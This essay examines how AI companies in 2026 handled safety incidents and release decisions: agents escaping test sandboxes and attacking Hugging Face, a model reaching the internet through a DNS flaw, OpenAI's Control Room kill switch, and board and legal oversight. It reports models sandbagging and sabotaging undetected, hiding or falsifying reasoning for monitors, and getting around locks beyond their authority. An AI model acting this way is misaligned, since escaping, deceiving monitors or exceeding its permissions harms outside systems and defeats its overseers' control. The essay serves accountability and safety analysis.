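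The training explanation is probably right, but the decisions still mattered. The attack required both agents inclined to break out and a test that gave them the opportunity. Better training might have prevented the attack even after the restart, but the agents also couldn't have attacked Hugging Face if the test hadn't been running.

OpenAI's leaders have a partial excuse for not acting on this evidence during training, because the company found much of it only afterwards, by reviewing millions of training and test records. But the agents had described their attempts at deception very openly in their written reasoning. Leaders make the decisions about monitoring, and they could have had more of that reasoning read during training.

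### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. Forkast lists Anthropic's case and the attack on Hugging Face among three major incidents within three weeks. Four companies under different leaders had similar accidents, so the personal failings of OpenAI's executives can't be the whole explanation.

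This could be because the four companies train their models in similar ways, which gives the models similar faults. It could also be because leaders facing the same competition make similar choices, such as testing dangerous abilities before securing the test environment. Comparing the companies can't easily separate these explanations, because both may apply to all four. As Lewontin's argument implies, if companies all monitor too little, monitoring can't explain the differences between them, even if more of it would prevent many incidents.

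Leadership might still explain why some companies have more incidents, or worse ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its approach to safety, told the *Times* that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI. He blamed very bad security and sloppy training, but said other companies weren't much better. OpenAI has had about a dozen such incidents, more than are known at any other company.

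That number depends partly on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes. OpenAI searched its old records, and its *Safety Systems* lists a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models that came with six initial reports. A company that hadn't searched or published as much would appear safer. The number also depends on how many agents a company runs, since more agents have more chances to misbehave.

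Some evidence for Kokotajlo's complaint about security doesn't depend on counting incidents. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems that could have let them read employees' messages. Stuckey first called the lengths they had gone to "pretty sad", though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Outside researchers find flaws at many companies, so the flaw itself is weak evidence, but Stuckey's first response was a poor way to treat a warning.

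### The September run and the Control Room

By August, OpenAI had changed its rules for responding to alarms. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false and are expected to pause the activity if they can't, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, unlike the discussion on the night before the Challenger launch. A similar rule might have led the on-call staff to stop the test on 27 June.

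On 20 September, staff responded to the escape through the DNS flaw, in which a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring alerted staff within 15 minutes, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The run should have stopped automatically. NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

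The monitoring worked this time and gave people a warning, but the automatic stop failed and they hesitated. They could have shut the run down much sooner. However, OpenAI hasn't reported any serious harm from the delay, so it doesn't count as a decision-level failure. The reviewer may have assumed the run was allowed to continue because it hadn't stopped. If so, having an automatic stop made it less likely that a person would step in. The operator of Uber's test car had also relied too heavily on automation.

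OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after this escape, and on 9 November it announced the Control Room, its system for halting research models within 35 seconds. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with the Control Room whether the job may continue. The check doesn't depend on researchers' own code, which they change constantly. If the Control Room fails, all research jobs it covers lose access to their models until it recovers.

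The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system triggers a stop. On 27 June, the Control Room would have made no difference, because staff had decided to let the test run. In September, it could have ended the run almost immediately if a monitor had triggered a stop. OpenAI now lets its monitoring model stop the most serious cases without waiting for a person.

No independent organisation has published a check of the system. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used the Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms. If false alarms are common, researchers who keep losing work will probably press for a higher threshold.

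*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI also now requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run, before any research job that uses agents can begin. If such a rule had been in place on 7 July, someone might have had to explain why it was safe to restart a test whose agents had taken over a server less than two weeks earlier.

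## Decisions to hold a model back

Lists of AI failures leave out the releases that companies stopped, which can make company leaders look more reckless than they are. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back because of test results, and OpenAI twice paused training.

| Date | Decision | Reason given | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners | Its hacking ability | Anthropic plans safeguards for a wider release of similar models |
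| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | It can't rule out "critical" hacking ability | Release begins on 3 September, with limits on hacking |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | The break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's test results | The largest training run restarts on 28 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Training resumes on 1 October |
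| 28 September | OpenAI says it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't stay reliably within its limits | GPT-6.2 Astra comes out on 17 November |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Before April, Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview internally and with a very small group of outsiders. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the feedback was "overwhelmingly clear" and that "we then decided to launch it this way", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). His "we" leaves it unclear who made the final decision.

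Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. That makes the case a weaker example of restraint, because a company gives up less by withholding a model it wasn't about to sell. But Anthropic still had to choose who would get the model. The usual argument for starting with trusted partners is that they can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic planned to refine new safeguards on its weaker Opus models and eventually offer models as capable as Mythos to everyone.

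People can get around access restrictions, as they can other safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* reports that Anthropic was soon investigating claims that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

The same article suggests another possible reason for the restriction. Demand for Anthropic's existing models was straining its computing power, and customers were running into usage limits and outages. A company in that position might prefer not to offer a new model to everyone. But Axios doesn't connect the shortage to Mythos, and a high price or a usage cap would have dealt with it without selecting customers. The shortage is better evidence of what the restriction cost Anthropic. If the company could barely serve the customers it had, it probably lost few sales by keeping Mythos from others.

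Choosing the customers also gave Anthropic influence over other businesses. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls deciding who gets access to the strongest models "a new form of power", but says that letting a government force a company to sell to its competitors would also have drawbacks.

By August, Anthropic's own staff were "heavily" using the later model Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called "Model 2" for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it said it routinely trained exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, so this isn't a clear case of holding a model back for safety. It does show that the public can't tell which models a company is using by looking at the ones it sells.

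### How OpenAI tested and limited Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "high" ability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "critical" ability also needs them during development, even if the company never intends to release it. The early results of August therefore affected work inside OpenAI as well as the launch.

Researchers started with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All of them were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against a well-protected browser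 and operating system, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

One of the two definitions of "critical" requires working attacks on "many" well-protected systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether these results were enough to meet it. It concluded on 1 September that they were.

OpenAI then decided that Astra's refusals and a separate set of filters were together good enough for a release. In tests with jailbreaks designed to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The other 8.5% would still have had to get past the filters. OpenAI announced that it would give Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people working on defence, and that everyone else would get a more restricted version. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*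 (2026) reports that even the release of this version began with a limited set of organisations.

Not all the results favoured a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

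OpenAI released Astra anyway. It pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which the model had instructions to evade its monitors, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. This is encouraging, but if Astra is better at hiding misbehaviour, some of the fall in flags could come from monitors missing more of it.

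The limits had a commercial cost. OpenAI had to spend computing power on software that monitored customers' use of Astra, and it warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Meanwhile, Anthropic was loosening its own safeguards after customers complained about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports Anthropic's claim that its updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. Customers who found Astra too restrictive could therefore switch to Anthropic.

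### The training pauses of August and September

In August, OpenAI paused trial-and-reward training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no start or end date for the pause. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

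Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company had also stopped running its most advanced models inside its research systems on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon allowed some code to run under tighter limits, then reviewed each job before letting it resume.

Anthropic faced similar evidence and made a different decision. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, although in its case someone had left them with internet access by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that on 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its report. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, or it may have been more willing to accept risk. It has since reported temporarily suspending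 some tests that gave models internet access, so the difference between the companies was smaller than it first appeared.

OpenAI paused training in September after the escape through the DNS flaw. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). It also restricted internal use of its most advanced models. Both training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

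During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before restarting training. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

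OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier, so outsiders couldn't question the decision beforehand. There was reason to question it, because METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it relied on in practice, but neither had verified this.

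### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and for how it told users what it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

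Suppose an agent repairing a program finds that a file it needs is locked. A lazy agent reports that it can't finish, while a persistent one looks for another way to open the file. Getting around the lock is useful if someone locked the file by accident, but it is a security breach if they locked it on purpose. Training that rewards finishing the job may encourage the agent to get around the lock in either case.

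This failure came less than a month after OpenAI praised the original Astra for staying within its limits. A good result for one version evidently doesn't guarantee that the next will behave the same way, even when their names are nearly the same.

Beaumont reports that researchers at OpenAI had raised the concerns. Jain explained the decision, but it isn't clear who made it. Without the scores, outsiders also can't easily tell whether this was a narrow failure or an obvious one. Jain's remarks also left unclear whether employees kept using the model.

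Holding back GPT-6.1 probably had a modest commercial cost for OpenAI. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing the decision. Customers had the original Astra in the meantime. Still, a seven-week delay matters in an industry where a rival may release a better model at any time.

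### Publicity, governments and nervous staff

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling investors how powerful the product is. But Altman had an interest in making the accusation, and four months later OpenAI was restricting Astra for much the same reason and getting similar publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested this might be the first time a leading laboratory had "hit the brakes" over what its own AI could do. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches people at most kinds of thinking.

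Publicity is a much poorer explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision before OpenAI did, and a model that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly does little to promote the company. Neither does a pause that follows a configuration error.

Governments influenced some releases. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The Information reported that Altman told staff only a small group of partners would get it at first. He later wrote in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic had recently withdrawn two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a directive from the Commerce Department. Because the government prompted both decisions, they are weak evidence of whether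 company leaders are willing to hold a model back.

The evidence of government pressure is weaker for the decisions in the table. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview about two months before the dispute over its later models. The day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, perhaps to look responsible. But Trump had called worries that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", so a delay was unlikely to impress him. Both companies were also taking part in a voluntary federal review of new models, which could have influenced them, but its details aren't public.

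OpenAI also needed to keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the August pause was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing badly behaved models, and that more researchers would have left without it. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, had recently left, as had several others who worked on safety or ethics. If Freedman is right, the researchers' ability to leave gave executives a stronger reason to pause.

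These motives can coexist with a real concern about safety. A company might restrict a model because it is dangerous and then enjoy the publicity. The specific test results make it hard to believe that any of the other motives fully explained the decision.

### Evidence about harm that didn't happen

When a company withholds a model, nobody knows whether releasing it would have caused harm. No incident follows whether the model was dangerous or harmless, so the lack of an incident is not evidence that the decision was right.

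A limited release provides some evidence about a model's risks, but it can be misleading because companies don't choose early users at random. Suppose a model would cause 40 serious hacking incidents a month if everyone could use it. If the company gave it to a random 5% of users for a month, it should expect two incidents, and the chance of seeing none would be about 14%. If those users were instead trusted organisations a hundred times less likely to misuse the model, the chance of seeing none would rise to about 98%. A month without incidents among trusted partners is therefore almost no evidence of what criminals might do with the model.

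The best indirect evidence comes from OpenAI's September pause. Its agents reached the live internet from environments that were supposed to contain them, and if training had continued, any model capable of finding those routes could have used them. The agents also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Programmers had corrected the mistake in February without realising that it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. This benefited people outside OpenAI, although the company could have looked for such flaws without stopping its training.

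OpenAI also recreated the temptation that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and added security systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This supports OpenAI's decision to release Astra, and suggests that a model more like Sol would have been dangerous in the same conditions. However, a model that recognised the bait as a test would get the same result as one that respected its limits.

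Other evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), these actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Mythos 5, and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The danger that companies cite when they hold back such models is more than speculation, but it is much less certain how often it would lead to harm among ordinary customers, who rarely ask a model to hack anything.

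Holding a model back can do harm that is just as hard to observe. Attackers might exploit a flaw in a hospital's systems that Mythos would have found, and nobody would know that the model could have helped.

### Employees' fears in November 2026

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Her Axios report of 24 November drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

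Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell access only through more limited products, for example in science or business. Employees and researchers told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several employees felt executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

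The sources were anonymous and some were outside the companies, so the report can't show what proportion of employees share these fears. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI had already found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes the claims about Astra's successors easier to believe. These claims also go further than the test results, because OpenAI had mostly told Astra to evade its monitors, while Mills's sources don't say that anyone told the newer models to.

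OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good objection to the proposal to keep the strongest models in-house, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were used only inside OpenAI.

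Neither company answered the complaint about executives directly, and it's hard to see what answer would have satisfied the employees. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from them in person, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's shares, which had recently begun trading, fell below their initial price before the market opened that day. The fall may have had other causes, but executives now must consider shareholders whenever they discuss a danger or delay a product.

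By late November neither company had announced a general halt to releases or training. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on developing the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The next day the company began adding a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT for everyday conversation. That model is separate from the unreleased ones that worry the employees, so releasing it is not a contradiction, but the release gives some idea of how narrow the companies' restraint has been so far.

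## Who can overrule a chief executive

Employees who think a release is dangerous can object or resign, but they usually can't stop it. A board of directors formally can, because it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, but by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to its investors. Four of the six voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

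OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman, but the company's value depended on employees who were free to leave. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Investors also pushed for Altman's return. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, a price no buyer would pay if the staff left.

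An employee could sign without trusting Altman. If she expected most of her colleagues to go, staying meant holding worthless shares in an empty company. Signing carried little risk for her and made the directors more likely to give in. Mira Murati, the technology chief and the board's choice as interim chief executive, wanted Altman back despite serious complaints about him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that he created chaos and was at times deceptive, but that she feared the company would collapse without him. While he was out, he asked her by text whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

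The directors had prepared badly. They gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done, and they told Microsoft only just before the announcement. If they had given documented examples, they might have kept enough staff to carry on. The board couldn't dismiss Altman without persuading the people whose departure would have destroyed the company, but the episode doesn't prove that a board can never dismiss a popular chief executive.

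Altman returned under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had voted against him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she worried the new members lacked their predecessors' safety experience, according to Piedmont Exedra. Microsoft took a non-voting board seat and gave it up in July 2024, saying it was satisfied with how OpenAI had rebuilt the board.

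### What the directors say they weren't told

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but too quickly and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check which incidents the firm considered.

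Former directors have since described several releases they knew too little about. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been launched without any communication with them. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to remove Altman, has said that the directors learned of the launch from Twitter. Microsoft also put GPT-4 into Bing in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the India launch as one of the warning signs that led the directors to act.

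The launch in India matters here because directors can't veto a release they haven't heard about. It doesn't meet the three-part test, since no particular harm is known to have followed from it. The launch also makes WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety less clear. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board with such doubts can't rely on his account of a safety review, even if it knows of no dangerous product.

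Much of this testimony comes from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Musk claimed that they had abandoned the charity's mission in order to enrich themselves, and he asked the court to remove both men. His lawyers also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was a paid witness answering a hypothetical question, so his answer isn't evidence that Altman did this.

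Some of the other witnesses had conflicts of interest. Musk owns a rival AI company, and Zilis works for another of his companies and has four children with him. Murati also runs a rival, but her evidence is more convincing because she criticised Altman while admitting that she had wanted him to stay.

Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that on 18 May an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk said that he would appeal and that nobody had ruled on the merits. He is right about the merits, so the verdict leaves open whether Altman misled his directors.

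### Who approves a release at OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions that left safety oversight with the Foundation. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand stronger safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own safety framework would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a director of the Foundation but not of the company, while most of the Foundation's other directors serve on both boards.

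Most decisions do not need to go to the committee. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) approves or rejects it. OpenAI gives the committee oversight of these decisions. In November 2026 the company described the process more weakly, saying only that its judgements "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That could be loose wording in a blog post, but a strict rule would make the review compulsory.

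OpenAI has never announced that the committee blocked a release. Executives may have withdrawn doubtful proposals before the committee needed to block them, or the committee may have agreed with the executives every time. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether the committee would overrule them, because OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision.

The committee's veto should be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. If the committee delays one model for a month, employees keep their jobs and their shares keep most of their value, so few people have a reason to threaten to leave. The 2023 board used its most drastic power, and it could hardly have used a milder one to stop releases it hadn't heard about.

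The veto still depends on what staff report to the committee, and the staff responsible for those reports have changed often. In July 2024, OpenAI moved its head of preparedness, whose team assessed catastrophic risks, to other work, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company had hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026, which is some evidence that it hadn't given up on the work.

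*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't specified how it would respond to a model with "critical" abilities. According to Axios, most of the framework dated from 2023, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic appoints a Responsible Scaling Officer to ensure it follows its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 versions of that policy, the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring both to agree limits Amodei's power if the officer is willing to refuse, but the officer has been a co-founder who works closely with him.

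The Trust is a small group of outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic. It cannot veto a release, but it can elect a majority of the company's directors, who could dismiss Amodei. Removing him this way would be slow, and trying it in a crisis could provoke the kind of employee threats to leave that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic has never announced that the Trust, the board or the officer stopped a release that Amodei wanted.

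Shareholders can also overrule the Trust. Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company's stock-market listing in the autumn of 2026 didn't by itself end the trustees' right to elect directors, but it changed who owns the shares and gave the directors a share price to worry about. Whether the trustees' powers are safer now depends on how many votes the founders and early investors kept, because public shareholders may care less about the company's original purpose.

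### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers' frameworks are vaguer about who makes the final decision. The table compares the rules for approving a powerful model, using the 2025 frameworks for every company except OpenAI.

| | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone he designates | The Foundation's safety committee |
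| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of which the Trust can elect |
| Google DeepMind | Safety researchers | Internal safety and compliance councils | Google's management |
| Meta | Research and risk reviewers | A group of senior leaders | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for each danger | Not clearly specified | Elon Musk |

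Google DeepMind's councils consist of Google's own people, and its framework gives no outsider a veto. A superior at Google could overrule its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, but that superior also has to think about Google's revenue.

The board is a weak check on the chief executive at Meta and xAI. Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which now owns xAI. After Zuckerberg reportedly decided against parental controls for Meta's companion chatbots, the staff who wanted them had nobody inside the company to appeal to. An engineer at xAI who thought Grok's image editing was dangerous would be in the same position.

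None of the five companies has announced that anyone used a formal veto against its chief executive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company would have little reason to publicise such a dispute.

### If a rival releases first

A safety framework can also let a developer relax its requirements. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reports that experts disagreed about the new framework, although several praised OpenAI for publishing it. OpenAI promised to announce any use of the clause and hasn't announced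 any, so it has probably never used it.

Like OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's earlier policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards in a similar situation, but only if it also pressed the US government to regulate. Under Meta's 2025 framework, one test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could become acceptable once a competitor's was equally dangerous.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can use another one. That is sometimes true, but it can lead every company to drop its safeguards and never restore them. Suppose 950 criminals want to misuse two similar models. 850 can get access to both, 50 only to the first and 50 only to the second. If the first company releases its model without safeguards, it helps 900 of them. The second company can then truthfully say that dropping its own safeguards would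 help only 50 more. After it does, the first company can say that restoring its safeguards would stop only 50. Each company's contribution looks small, although together they help all 950.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk doesn't solve this, because helping 50 more criminals may not seem a "meaningful" increase when 900 already have help. A better clause would require the company to restore its safeguards as soon as the rival did, and to say in advance how it would check.

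### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Goldman (2026) writes in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that the company would no longer unilaterally hold off on developing a model merely because it didn't yet know how to make it safe. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic has a significant lead over its rivals and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. It also commits the company to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports.

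Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and that it couldn't meet some of the security standards in its old policy without help from governments or the rest of the industry. These are serious reasons. A developer that stops also loses influence over laws and industry standards, and many of its researchers might leave for a company that hasn't stopped.

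But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and the new condition removes the promise in that situation. In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, none would have to stop, however dangerous their models became. Chris Painter of METR also warned that without a fixed threshold, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

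Anthropic's rules required the board to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, so presumably neither objected strongly enough to stop this one. The directors may have found the argument convincing. Either way, if a company can delete a pledge with its own board's approval, the pledge restrains it only as far as it fears criticism for deleting it.

Barkett and colleagues' test for drift is whether a company changes its framework after competitive events or after new safety information. Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for its February 2026 change, and OpenAI's April 2025 clause is explicitly about rivals. OpenAI's August 2026 rewrite, however, followed the attack on Hugging Face and the Astra results. The first two changes look more like drift, but three changes are too few to establish a pattern.

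Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview later in 2026, after dropping its pledge. This complicates the criticism, because it shows that a company can hold a model back without having promised to. But the restriction was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause in development would have been. Goldman's broader complaint is that safety depends on a few executives who are fierce rivals, and Anthropic's new policy increases that dependence.

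### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance. Other duties include reporting critical safety incidents to the state and sharing assessments of catastrophic risk (Fortune, 2025). Nathan Calvin of the non-profit Encode accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken these requirements before the bill became law. The law lets companies choose who approves a release and does not require a state official to agree. However, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but the published framework at least gives the state written commitments to enforce.

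New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. Neither state's law creates a regulator that must approve a model before launch, the way the FAA approves aircraft.

The Next Web (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. Such an order could overrule a chief executive, but it would come after the launch and wouldn't necessarily stop the company from using the model internally in California. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also asks developers to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level, up to the board. Meta declined to sign it. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May partly to show how its practices fit the code and California's law.

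*Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft US federal law that Wiblin says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. The law would let the government stop AI training, but only if the commerce secretary personally approved each case and convinced a federal court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports, which would undo most of the laws in California and New York.

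Courts have good reasons to demand evidence before they halt a business, and an official could abuse a power that was too easy to use. But the draft puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop, as NASA's managers did with Thiokol's engineers. The government would also have to collect its evidence from the company it wanted to stop, with fewer public reports to start from.

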